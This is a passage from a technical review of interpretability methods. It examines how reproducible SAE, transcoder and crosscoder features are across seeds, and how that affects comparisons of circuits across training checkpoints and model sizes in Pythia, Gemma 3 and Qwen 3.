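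After tuning, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. SAEs built from the least reproducible features did much worse, and those built from a random sample of the pool fell in between. The most reproducible dictionary was also competitive with an ordinary TopK SAE on SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests. A modest number of source SAEs was enough for stable features to dominate, although each extra run takes more compute.

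These results show that an SAE can omit unstable features with little loss on average. They are weaker evidence about agreement between runs, because the researchers picked the features for their high reappearance rates. A stricter test would be to build two pooled SAEs from separate groups of runs and compare them after tuning. Tuning also moved some features towards directions that reappear less often, which Gerasimov and colleagues take as a sign that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction. Choosing features by reappearance would probably also exclude ones like the Supreme Court citation feature, which Paulo and Belrose found in only one run.

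### Starting a transcoder from the MLP's neurons

The MLP's neurons are the same in every run, so they can serve as a reference for transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski use them in what they call neuron initialization. They set each encoder vector to the input direction of a randomly chosen neuron (gate plus up, or gate minus up), add 10% random noise, set every decoder vector to zero, and train as usual. The transcoder reaches the same loss faster and has fewer dead features.

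The effect on alignment appears large. In a TopK transcoder with 262,144 features on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of encoder vectors with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron rises from 11% to 92%, and the share for decoder vectors rises from 12% to 93%.

However, the encoder figure mostly measures how many features stayed near their starting point. With 10% noise, each encoder vector starts with a cosine of about 0.995 to a neuron direction, so all of them pass the 0.5 test before training. Training then reduced the share to 92%. In this codebase, many features also stay close to a random start, so staying near a neuron direction does not show that the data favoured it. A useful control would start the encoders at made-up directions and count how many stay near those.

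The decoder figure is better evidence, because the decoders start at zero. For a squared-error loss, each training step pushes the decoder vector of feature $i$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z_i\,(\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\hat y)\big],$$

the remaining error averaged over tokens and weighted by the feature's activation. If the encoder detects inputs that activate a neuron, the MLP's output on those inputs contains that neuron's output vector, and the decoder can learn it. That part comes from the MLP. But the starting encoder determined which inputs the feature responded to, and so which neuron it was likely to learn.

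In a run with 32 active features per token, only 31% of features passed a stricter test, which required them to match both the encoder and decoder directions of the same neuron at 0.7. That is about 80,000 features, or about four for each of the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. Ordinary training at this width already finds an output match for 93% of neurons, so most of the additional neuron features must be repeats.

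Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron initialization did recover some missing neurons in a different kind of model, a mixture-of-experts model, which splits each MLP into many small ones and runs only a few on each token. At layer 26 of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the share of neurons with a matching feature rose from 25.6% to 44.0%. But some features kept an encoder close to their starting neuron without ever learning a matching decoder. These look like leftovers from the initialization, and a test based on encoders alone would count them as recovered neurons.

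Two further methods from the same researchers push features towards neurons or sparse combinations of neurons throughout training. With these methods, more than 60% of active features match a neuron and reconstruction is only slightly worse, but they can cause feature splitting and absorption.

Neuron initialization also makes seed comparisons harder to interpret. The 262,144 features start from only 20,480 directions, so each direction is used by about 13 features. Two runs with different seeds therefore begin with almost the same encoder vectors in a different order, and nearly every encoder has a match in the other run before training. Any gain in agreement would have to be measured against that starting level, not against the agreement between randomly initialized transcoders.

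### Agreement from a shared start

The same problem affects any dictionaries that begin from common weights. Suppose a feature starts at the unit vector $s$ in both runs and ends with a cosine of $c$ to it in each. If $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the directions in which the two runs moved it, perpendicular to $s$ and of length one, the final vectors have the cosine

$$c^2+(1-c^2)\,(u_A\cdot u_B).$$

Even if the two movements are unrelated, so that $u_A\cdot u_B$ is zero, the cosine is above 0.7 whenever $c$ exceeds 0.84. The feature would then count as shared although the runs learned nothing in common about it. This is why Paulo and Belrose distrust matches between layers in Gemma Scope, where every SAE started from the same seed.

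A recent result on image-and-text models shows how easy the problem is to miss. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, study how a language model's features change when it learns to process images. To check stability, they retrained SAEs on eight layers of PaliGemma 2 with a different seed and data order. Features with the same index in the two runs had an average cosine of 0.93, and 84% had a cosine of at least 0.9, far above the agreement in other seed studies.

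These runs did not start independently, because a feature's best match had the same number in more than 99.5% of cases. With 16,384 features and independent random starts, only about one match per layer would be expected to share a number by chance. Batra and colleagues start their PaliGemma 2 SAEs from Gemma Scope SAEs for the underlying language model, then adapt them on 50,000 image-question pairs. The new seed therefore changed the order of the data and any other random choices, but apparently not the starting weights. The 0.93 measures how reproducible the adaptation is, so it cannot be compared with the 30% or 42% that Paulo and Belrose report.

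Batra and colleagues also trained SAEs from random weights on another model, LLaVA-MORE, and found that these stayed uncorrelated with the original language-model dictionary. But they also compared these features by index, so the comparison cannot detect the same features in a different order. The randomly initialized SAEs reconstructed worse than those that started from a finished dictionary, but they had only the same short training.

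The average of 0.93 is ambiguous even as a measure of adaptation. If features typically kept a cosine of 0.96 with their starting vectors, unrelated movements in the two runs would already produce 0.92. If they kept only 0.90, unrelated movements would produce 0.81, so an average of 0.93 would mean that the two runs had moved the features in similar directions. The evidence is clearer for the ten features that Batra and colleagues link most strongly to spatial reasoning. They selected these from features whose cosine with the starting vector had fallen to 0.881 or lower, yet the ten had an average cosine of 0.98 between the two runs. By the formula above, the two runs' movements must have had a cosine of roughly 0.9 or more with each other, so the change in these features does seem to come from the data and not from the shared start.

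## What does this mean for comparing circuits across training checkpoints?

A circuit can look different at two checkpoints even if the model did not change between them. If a researcher trains a separate transcoder on each checkpoint, a feature may appear in the first circuit but not in the second. The model may have lost that feature, or the second transcoder may have learned a different one. The researcher cannot tell which happened from the two circuits alone. Training two transcoders on the same checkpoint shows how much their features can differ without any change in the model. Training a single dictionary on all the checkpoints avoids the need to match features between dictionaries, but it can also show changes that did not happen in the model.

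### The same-model control

If few features match between transcoders trained on two checkpoints, that doesn't necessarily mean the model's circuit changed, because transcoders trained on the same model with different seeds can also share few features. Shabalin and Piotrowski's narrowest TopK transcoders shared 30% of their features across seeds. At that rate, if a circuit at an early checkpoint has ten features, we should expect three to have a match in a later checkpoint's transcoder even if the model hasn't changed. At a width of 262,144, where their transcoders shared about 8%, we should expect fewer than one match.

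This overlap on an unchanged model is the same-model control. Only a lower overlap is evidence that the model changed, and a single small circuit can rarely provide that evidence. The table assumes that each of the ten features matches independently with the same probability.

| Same-model control | Expected matches out of 10 | Chance of no match | Chance of at most one match |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
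| 30% | 3.0 | 3% | 15% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 11% | 38% |
| 8% | 0.8 | 43% | 81% |

With a control match rate of 8%, finding no matches would be unsurprising. Pooling circuits from many prompts helps by providing more features to compare. With 100 features and a control match rate of 30%, we would expect 30 matches, and 20 or fewer would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The uncertainty is larger if the circuits share features.

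Features in a circuit may match more often than the average feature. A feature can enter the circuit for a prompt only if it fires on that prompt, so frequently active features have more chances to be included, and in wide TopK transcoders these features also reappear more often. At a width of 262,144, shared features accounted for 20% of all activations, so 20% is a better guess than 8% for the chance that a random active feature is shared. Circuit tracing then keeps the most influential features, which could raise or lower that figure. It is safer to measure the control on the circuit itself, by tracing the same prompts with two transcoders of different seeds on one checkpoint and matching the features in those circuits.

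The control transcoders need the same width, sparsity, training text and number of tokens as the transcoders being compared. If the transcoders for the two checkpoints were initialized with the same weights, their overlap will be too high to compare with a control that used different seeds.

The control should also be run at both checkpoints, because agreement between seeds can change as the model trains. Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable SAE features on an untrained GPT-2 than on the trained one. Suppose agreement between seeds is 15% at the early checkpoint and 30% at the late one, and the overlap between the checkpoints is 18%. That overlap is well below the late control, but the early transcoder might have matched no better even if the model had not changed.

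If the two controls are similar, we can roughly estimate the fraction $s$ of features that the model kept. If a kept feature has a match in a separately trained dictionary with probability $r$, the expected overlap is about $s\,r$. An overlap of 21% with a control of 30% ($r=0.3$) gives $s=0.7$, so the model would have kept about 70% of its features, although 79% have no match. This estimate assumes that the kept features are as reproducible as the rest. It is too high if the model mostly kept common features, which match more easily.

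### Mismatches also change the edges

An edge has a direct counterpart only if the features at both ends do. If the two ends match independently, a control of 30% for features implies 9% for edges, and 8% implies 0.6%. Some of the missing edges may still be present in another form. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) trained TopK SAEs from six seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M and computed how strongly each feature at the earlier layer affected each feature at the later one. When the features of two seeds were paired one to one, one seed's graph reconstructed the other's with a score of only 0.22, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no edges. Writing each feature as a sparse combination of the other seed's features raised the score to 0.57. So the two graphs partly describe the same computation but divide it differently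 among their features.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from features that only just fail to fire. For the features active in one seed, the sparse combinations reconstructed 0.85 of the graph when they could use every feature of the other seed, but only 0.47 when limited to those active on the same token, as an ordinary circuit is. Li's SAEs keep the 32 highest-scoring features. If a feature ranks 32nd in one run and its counterpart ranks 33rd in another, only the first is in the circuit, although their scores may be almost equal. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop in reconstruction, compared with 11% for a random 10%.

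A small change in the model could move a feature across the cutoff in the same way. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, switching off one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, and weakening it by a tenth did so in 19% to 25%. It is therefore worth checking whether a counterpart scored just below the cutoff before concluding that a later checkpoint has lost a feature. This problem is smaller for ReLU dictionaries, where activations shrink smoothly to zero. In a public ReLU pair, features that switched on or off accounted for 5% of the change in activations.

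### One dictionary for every checkpoint

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint and records the activations at one layer. If $a^{\theta}(x)$ is the activation vector of checkpoint $\theta$ on token $x$, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta}W_{\text{enc}}^{\theta}\,a^{\theta}(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^{\theta}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}.$$

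Here $\sigma$ is a sparse nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each feature has a single activation $f_i(x)$, shared by all checkpoints, and a separate decoder vector $d_i^{\theta}$ for each one. In the version with an L1 penalty, training minimizes

$$\sum_{\theta}\|a^{\theta}(x)-\hat a^{\theta}(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{\theta}\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i^{\theta}\|_2.$$

The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because the crosscoder could otherwise lower the penalty by making activations arbitrarily small and decoder vectors correspondingly longer. If a feature is not useful at a checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its decoder vector there towards zero. The vector's length across checkpoints therefore indicates when the feature formed and how strong it became. For example, a feature with activation 2 on some token and decoder lengths of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.9 at three checkpoints contributes vectors of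 length 0.1, 1.2 and 1.8. The angle between a feature's decoder vectors at two checkpoints shows how far its direction turned.

Crosscoders trained with different seeds may still learn partly different features. But a single crosscoder uses the same list of features for every checkpoint, so its seed cannot make the list differ between checkpoints.

Three studies have applied this idea to pretraining. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) followed features throughout the training of two Pythia models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared a few checkpoints at which a model's grammar or activations had changed markedly. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied a crosscoder to the weights of the unembedding matrix instead of to activations. This matrix has one row for each token and turns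 a model's final vector into a score for each possible next token. This study used a joint dictionary because matching separately trained ones is error-prone.

| Study | What the dictionary reconstructs | Models | Checkpoints in each dictionary |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Ge and colleagues | Residual stream at a middle layer | Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B | 32 |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Residual stream at a middle layer | Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, about 1B parameters each | 2 or 3 |
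| He and colleagues | Rows of the unembedding matrix | Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, and OLMo-2-7B | 32 |

### What the crosscoders found

In Pythia, many features start to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Ge and colleagues found that most features that emerged from then on lasted for more than 60% of the sampled checkpoints, while some other features were already present in the random initial weights and later faded. The unembedding matrix also changed most between steps 512 and 1,600.

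Simple features tend to form first. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But across 100 random features from Pythia-160M, the correlation between a feature's complexity, as rated by a language model, and when it peaked was only 0.31.

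Bayazit and colleagues found a similar progression in subject–verb agreement, the choice between "is" and "are" after a subject. They estimated how much removing a feature would reduce each checkpoint's preference for the correct verb, then divided the effect at one checkpoint by the sum across the checkpoints compared. If the effects at two checkpoints are 0.1 and 0.3, the later one's share is 0.75. In Pythia, many important features at 1 billion training tokens detected particular words or word fragments, such as "-ans". By 286 billion tokens, detectors for broader classes such as prepositions had become important. The model's accuracy on the task had hardly changed since 4 billion tokens, so stable accuracy does not imply that the features behind it stayed the same.

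Ge and colleagues also found that most features' decoder vectors turned sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost perpendicular to their earlier directions, and turned more slowly afterwards. For features that had barely formed by then, the early vectors are very short, so their directions may mean little. But if an established feature turned this far, matching separately trained dictionaries by cosine similarity would count it as missing even if it still fired on the same text. A control that compares two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint would not reveal this error, because the model's directions are the same for both. Comparing activations on the same tokens would help to identify such cases.

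#### How far these results depend on the dictionary

The overall timing was similar in most repetitions. Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on two more Pythia-160M models with other seeds and on a version of GPT-2, and again saw features emerge around step 1,000. Changing the crosscoder's training text or using half as many checkpoints made little difference. However, the different seeds were used to train the language models, so these tests do not show whether a second crosscoder trained on the same model would find the same features.

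Bayazit and colleagues trained each crosscoder with three seeds. They report reconstruction quality and the number of unused features, both averaged over the seeds, but not how many individual features reappeared from one seed to another.

He and colleagues give the clearest example of a result that is stable overall but uncertain in detail. The main reorganization fell in the same window in 20 of their 21 dictionaries for Pythia, and in an adjacent window in the other. But the shares of features that faded early, persisted or emerged late varied with the dictionary's width, its sparsity and the checkpoints it included. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features faded early, compared with 0.02% in one whose first checkpoint was step 256.

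The evidence that many features form around step 1,000 is therefore stronger than the evidence that one particular feature formed then. Circuit comparisons depend on claims about particular features, and none of the three studies tests such claims by matching features across crosscoder seeds.

### How a crosscoder can create false changes

A model may have a feature even if the feature's decoder vector for that model is short. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways in which an L1 penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. The paper compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, but both problems can also arise in comparisons of pretraining checkpoints.

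They call the first problem complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature fires with activation 1, and its true contribution at some checkpoint has length $s$. If the decoder vector points in the right direction and has length $m$, the loss for that feature is

$$(s-m)^2+\lambda m,$$

which is lowest at $m=s-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. Let $\lambda$ be 0.8, and let the true contribution grow from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 over four checkpoints. The decoder lengths will be 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The feature seems to appear at the third checkpoint, although the model had it from the start. Shrinkage can therefore make a feature look newer than it is, and make gradual growth look abrupt.

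The other problem, latent decoupling, divides one concept between two features. If a concept contributes a vector of length 1 at both checkpoints, a shared feature has an L1 penalty of $1+1=2$. Two separate features, each with a decoder vector at only one checkpoint, have a penalty of 1 each, so the total is also 2. The penalty therefore does not favour the shared feature, and a circuit comparison could show one feature vanishing and another replacing it when nothing had changed. Training a BatchTopK crosscoder should favour the shared feature, because it uses one active feature instead of two.

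Minder and colleagues looked for both problems in features that were "chat-only" by the usual measure, meaning that their decoder vector for the base model was at most a fifth as long as the one for the chat model. To test such a feature, they took its chat decoder vector $d^{\text{chat}}$ and found the multiple that best explains the activations $h$ of each model:

$$\beta^{\text{model}}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x\big\|\beta f(x)\,d^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{model}}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

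A feature is specific to the chat model if the ratio $\beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is close to zero, and shared by both models if it is close to one. Versions of this ratio that separate the two problems showed that most of the 3,176 features labelled chat-only in an L1 crosscoder were not specific to the chat model, whereas most of those in a BatchTopK crosscoder were.

They also tested whether these features caused the difference in behaviour by adding the features' contributions to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features with the largest difference in decoder length reduced the gap to the chat model's predictions by 50% over the first few tokens of a reply, and the other half reduced it by 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by this difference did not identify the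 more important half.

Bayazit and colleagues used an L1 crosscoder, so shrinkage and decoupling may affect their features. Their measure of importance does not solve this problem. If a feature's decoder vector is zero at some checkpoint, removing the feature has no effect there, so its importance will be zero even if the model had the concept. For features with a usable decoder vector, the measure did improve on decoder length. In one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints, their measure had a correlation of 0.93 with the effect of removing each feature, while decoder length had a correlation of only 0.32. In most other comparisons, the correlation for decoder length was above 0.75.

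Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong contributions but rises about as steeply as L1 for weak ones, so some shrinkage is still possible. To check decoder length against a separate measure, they trained simple classifiers at each checkpoint to predict from the model's activations whether a feature fired. The classifiers made smaller errors where the decoder vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error. This supports using length as a general guide to a feature's strength, but not as proof of the exact step at which a weak feature first appeared.

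The ratio test would also need care when applied to pretraining checkpoints, because it tests whether the later checkpoint's feature direction is present in the earlier checkpoint's activations. If the feature's direction changed between checkpoints, the ratio could be close to zero even though the earlier model already represented the same concept.

#### Features that split over time

A crosscoder feature has one activation per token, shared across all checkpoints. If a model gradually changes what a feature responds to, the crosscoder may need a new feature to represent the later behaviour. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long passages of repeated text. Each existed during a separate period of training, appearing and disappearing abruptly. Larger dictionaries divided this concept among more features, although after step 2,000 almost every checkpoint used exactly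 one of them.

Someone comparing two of these checkpoints would see one feature replace another in the circuit, even though the model may only have refined a single feature. Ge and colleagues consider such splitting rare and saw it mainly in features that fire often, but those features are also the most likely to enter a circuit. Minder and colleagues note the same limitation in their setting, where a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to fire on different text.

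Dead features were a smaller problem. Every crosscoder for Pythia and BLOOM had fewer than 20 features that never fired in the validation data. The L1 crosscoder for OLMo's checkpoints at 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens had 425, out of 16,384.

### Why crosscoder features do not form transcoder circuits

The crosscoders in these studies reconstruct residual stream activations, so, like SAEs, they do not provide edges that hold for every input. Ge and colleagues trace the effects of one layer's features on the model's output, and Bayazit and colleagues leave circuits across several layers to future work.

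The shared encoder also makes it harder to explain a feature's activation within a single checkpoint. In a transcoder circuit, each edge into a feature accounts for part of the score that makes the feature fire. A crosscoder feature's score is a sum of contributions from all checkpoints. Suppose the early checkpoint contributes 0.2 and the late one 1.8. With a ReLU and no bias, the feature's activation is 2 for both checkpoints, but edges within the early checkpoint can explain only a tenth of it. A crosscoder that predicted each checkpoint's MLP output from all the MLP inputs would have the same problem. Giving each checkpoint its own activations would avoid this, but the crosscoder would lose the shared activation that keeps its features aligned.

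The comparison also depends on where the circuit is traced from. Circuits traced back from a model's output depend on the unembedding matrix, which also changes during training. He et al. found that at step 512, a simple classifier could tell almost without error from Pythia-6.9B's final vector whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. A circuit traced from the verb scores could miss the earlier features that already encoded the subject's number. Tracing from one of those features instead would separate changes in the circuit from changes in the unembedding matrix.

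Memory and computation also limit how many checkpoints a crosscoder can include, because both grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on models of about one billion parameters, which took roughly six hours on one high-end graphics processor for two checkpoints and twelve hours for three.

### Carrying one transcoder forward

Another option is to train a transcoder on one checkpoint and then fine-tune it on each later one. Each feature would keep its index while its encoder and decoder vectors adjusted to the new model. Every checkpoint would have an ordinary transcoder with its own input-independent edges, which a crosscoder cannot provide. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) takes a similar approach with SAEs, using a continual series called SAE-Track to follow features across a model's training. No published study appears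 to have done the same with transcoders on pretraining checkpoints.

The closest 2026 work uses transcoders to describe a change directly. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a base model with a version fine-tuned for reasoning. It trains a sparse transcoder on the difference between their MLPs, so that roughly

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x)\approx\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)+\sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i.$$

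Every feature of such an adapter represents something that fine-tuning changed. With the adapters in place, the base model gave answers as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of that model's gain in accuracy.

If this method were applied to two pretraining checkpoints with identical MLPs, the difference would be zero and the adapter would need no features, whatever its seed, which is a useful baseline. When the MLPs differ, though, adapters with different seeds might still divide the difference into different features. The method also does not explain the computation that both models share, so on its own it could not show a whole circuit at either checkpoint. Between distant checkpoints, the difference could be as complicated as the MLP itself.

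Separately trained transcoders can make the model look less stable than it was, but a transcoder carried forward from the previous checkpoint could make it look more stable, because a feature that keeps its index and direction may be left over from that checkpoint.

Here, the same-model control could be to continue training the transcoder on the old checkpoint for as many steps as on the new one, which would show how far its features drift when the model stays the same. Only larger movement on the new checkpoint would be evidence that the model had changed. If a feature hardly moves, removing it and measuring how much the transcoder's error increases at the new checkpoint would show whether it still contributes. Another test would be to carry a second transcoder backwards from the last checkpoint, so that its leftover features would come from later in training. If the forward and backward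 transcoders gave different circuits at the same intermediate checkpoint, at least part of the difference would have to come from where they started, because both would describe the same model.

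## What does it mean for comparing circuits across model sizes?

Checkpoints of one model have activation vectors with the same number of dimensions, but models of different sizes usually do not. In Gemma 3, the residual stream has 1,152 dimensions in the 1B model and 5,376 in the 27B model. Cosine similarity is defined only for vectors with the same number of dimensions, so it can't compare feature vectors from these two models. The larger model also has 62 layers instead of 26, so it is not obvious which layers to compare.

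A researcher could train a crosscoder on both models, since it has a separate encoder and decoder for each, but it would be no better for tracing circuits than a crosscoder trained on checkpoints. To compare transcoder circuits, the researcher has to match features through something the models share, such as input text, a verbal description, or an effect on the predicted next token.

### What each kind of match can get wrong

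The usual method is to run the same text through both models and correlate the features' activations. Suppose two rare features each fire at a constant strength, one on $n_A$ tokens and the other on $n_B$, with $m$ tokens in common. Their correlation is then about

$$\rho\approx\frac{m}{\sqrt{n_A\,n_B}}.$$

If a small model's feature fires on all 1,000 occurrences of "bank" in the text, and a large model's feature fires only on the 900 that refer to a financial institution, their correlation is 0.95. It is this high because the other meaning is rare in the text. The two would count as the same feature, although only the large model's feature separates the two meanings. A comparison across model sizes should reveal this kind of difference.

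Features with broad responses are also easy to match by mistake. Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and recorded how features and neurons of Gemma 3 4B responded at each position in a line. One feature's response curve had no sharp peak and correlated above 0.7 with the curves of 462 neurons, but the feature's encoder did not align with any of those neurons. Comparing encoders exposes such false matches within one model, but this check is not available between models of different sizes.

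Matching features by description can pair ones that have different roles in the circuit. A feature that fires when the word "accountant" appears in the text and one that makes the model say "accountant" next could both be labeled "accountant". Comparisons of whole circuits often rely on labels too. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that circuits for multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude, a far larger model from Anthropic. But people grouped and named the nodes in these circuit diagrams, so the diagrams can look similar even if the individual features correspond poorly.

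If two models of different sizes have the same vocabulary, we can compare the causal effects of their features by removing a feature from each model and measuring how the next-token probabilities change. But two features at different steps of the same circuit can have the same effect. For example, if an "accountant" feature activates a "say *an*" feature, removing either makes "an" less likely. Testing both on a prompt about an octopus would tell them apart, because only the "say *an*" feature should matter there.

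Because the models share a vocabulary, token scores can also partly replace a comparison of decoder vectors. Multiplying a feature's decoder vector by the model's unembedding matrix gives one score per token, whatever the model's size, and these lists of scores can be correlated across models. Requiring a match in both activations and token scores would be somewhat like the double rule for encoder and decoder. Token scores would work best in late layers, because early features affect the output mostly through later features, and the scores leave out these indirect effects.

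### How well do SAE features match between models?

*Towards Universality* gives the most useful numbers, although it compares architectures rather than sizes. Its two main models, Pythia-160M and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, both have 768 dimensions, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of each model. They searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia feature, then repeated the search with a second Pythia model trained from another seed and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

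| Where the researchers looked for a match | Average best correlation |
|---|---:|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 already appears in the first row, the same-model control. A new model seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and a new architecture by 0.02 more. The true effect of the architecture may be a little larger. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so the search in Mamba had twice as many candidates, which tends to raise the best correlation.

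More than 30% of Pythia features matched a Mamba feature with a correlation above 0.95, but the best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both features in a pair responded to the same theme, because they responded most strongly to different examples of it. The link between complexity and poor matching was weaker for two sets of SAEs trained on the same model, so some of the disagreement about complex features seems to come from differences between the models. A high average correlation between a small and a large model could similarly come mostly from single-token features, while the features that distinguish the models match poorly.

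A Pythia feature's best match in Mamba was usually at about the same relative depth. For a feature at layer 5 of 12, the match was near layer 10 of 24. This suggests comparing layers by relative depth when models differ in size, but there are exceptions. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that Gemma 3 4B forms a clear representation of position within a line at layers 18 to 22 of 34, much later than researchers had previously found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

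Individual neurons had almost no counterparts between Pythia and Mamba. Even among transformers that differ only in their seed, an earlier study cited in *Towards Universality* found that 1% to 5% of neurons were universal. The transcoder features that copy neurons are the most likely to reappear when a transcoder is retrained on the same model. If neurons rarely correspond between models, these features could be among the hardest to match between sizes, despite being the most stable within each size. Nobody appears to have tested this.

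### The same width means something different at each size

When transcoders have the same width for every model, larger models have fewer features per neuron, so the comparison may not be fair. The table shows this for Google's sparser transcoders on Gemma 3, which all have 262,144 features. The last column, from Shabalin and Piotrowski, gives the average share of neuron features in the second half of each model's layers.

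| Model | Neurons per layer | Transcoder features per neuron | Two features per neuron, as a share of the dictionary | Actual share of neuron features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 38 | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 26 | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 17 | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 12 | 16.4% | 17.7% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the trend in the last column to the number of neurons, $N$, growing with model size while the transcoder width, $M$, stays fixed. A transcoder that copied each neuron once for each sign of its activation would have two neuron features per neuron, and these would make up $2N/M$ of the dictionary. The trend therefore need not mean that larger models do more of their computation in single, readable neurons.

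The formula accounts for most of the rise. From the 4B to the 27B model, it predicts growth by a factor of 2.1, and the actual factor is 2.5. The 1B model's share is well below the prediction, so over the whole range the actual share grows almost fivefold while the predicted share triples. In Qwen 3, where the public transcoders have 163,840 features, the formula is enough to explain the whole increase. Between the 1.7B and 14B models, it predicts growth from 7.5% to 21.3%, a factor of 2.8, while the actual share grows from 3.8% to 9.4%, a factor of 2.5.

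Single layers can deviate much more from the formula. Neuron features make up 37.1% of the dictionary, or about 97,000 features, two-thirds of the way up Gemma 3 27B at a slightly looser cosine threshold of 0.6. That is 2.3 features for each signed neuron, compared with 1.1 at the same relative depth in the 1B model. This transcoder must contain many repeated or split neuron features, and the constant dictionary width does not explain why.

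The trend also depends on how neuron features are counted. In the second half of the layers, they make up 48% of the features active on a typical token in the 1B model and 53%, 43% and 55% in the larger ones, so this share does not rise steadily. Their share of circuit nodes does. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept the 25 most influential features per token, neuron features made up 45%, 56%, 66% and 72% of the nodes in the last third of the layers. If neuron features are as reproducible in the other models as they are at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, late-layer circuits should agree better between transcoder seeds in larger models. The same-model control would then differ by size, and a control measured on the small model could not replace one measured on the large model.

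Widening the transcoder in proportion to the number of neurons would also affect the comparison. The 27B model's transcoder would need about 550,000 features to match the 4B model's 26 features per neuron, and the extra width would probably lower the agreement between seeds. The number of concepts a model represents also need not grow in proportion to its number of neurons. A claimed effect of model size is more convincing if it appears both at a fixed width and at a fixed number of features per neuron.

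### Larger models can also have more active features

The number of active features may change with model size even when the width does not. In the Gemma transcoders in the table, L0 stays between 41 and 47 at the layer two-thirds of the way up. In the Qwen 3 transcoders, it rises from 19 for the 1.7B model to 35, 44 and 56 for the 4B, 8B and 14B models.

Extra layers add to this difference. If each model's L0 were the same at every layer, the 1.7B model, with 28 layers, would have about 530 active features per token, and the 14B model, with 40 layers, about 2,240. A circuit for the larger model could then be built from about four times as many features, so the count of almost any kind of feature would tend to rise with model size.

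A circuit with more active features is not necessarily more complete. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a replacement score for each model, which measures how much of the computation runs through transcoder features rather than through the transcoders' error. A circuit with the full MLPs would score 1. The median falls from 0.62 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.49 for the 27B model, and from 0.49 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.40 for the 14B model. A concept that seems missing from a larger model's circuit may therefore be part of the error.

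### An example: does planning emerge with scale?

Hanna and Ameisen compared circuits in five Qwen 3 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, using the same transcoder width of 163,840 for each. They tested whether the models plan ahead. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant", so the correct article depends on a word it has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen count this as planning only if the model has an internal representation of "accountant" that causes it to write both that word and a suitable context for it, here "an".

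The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models chose "an" correctly some of the time, and the 14B model did so in more than 80% of the cases that required "an". This result comes from the models' answers alone, so the choice of transcoder can't affect it. In a related task about choosing between "is" and "are", the small models still gave the right number of animals after being given the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", so their failures there were not simply a lack of knowledge.

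The claim that this ability comes from planning does depend on transcoders. In the 14B model's circuit, features for accounting activate features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen used the same rule to find planning features in every model. A feature had to be active on the last token of the prompt, and it had to either promote the planned word directly or have that word in at least five of its ten strongest examples. Because the rule defines planning features by their relation to the planned word, it doesn't require matching individual features between model sizes. However, it can group features that detect the word with features that produce it.

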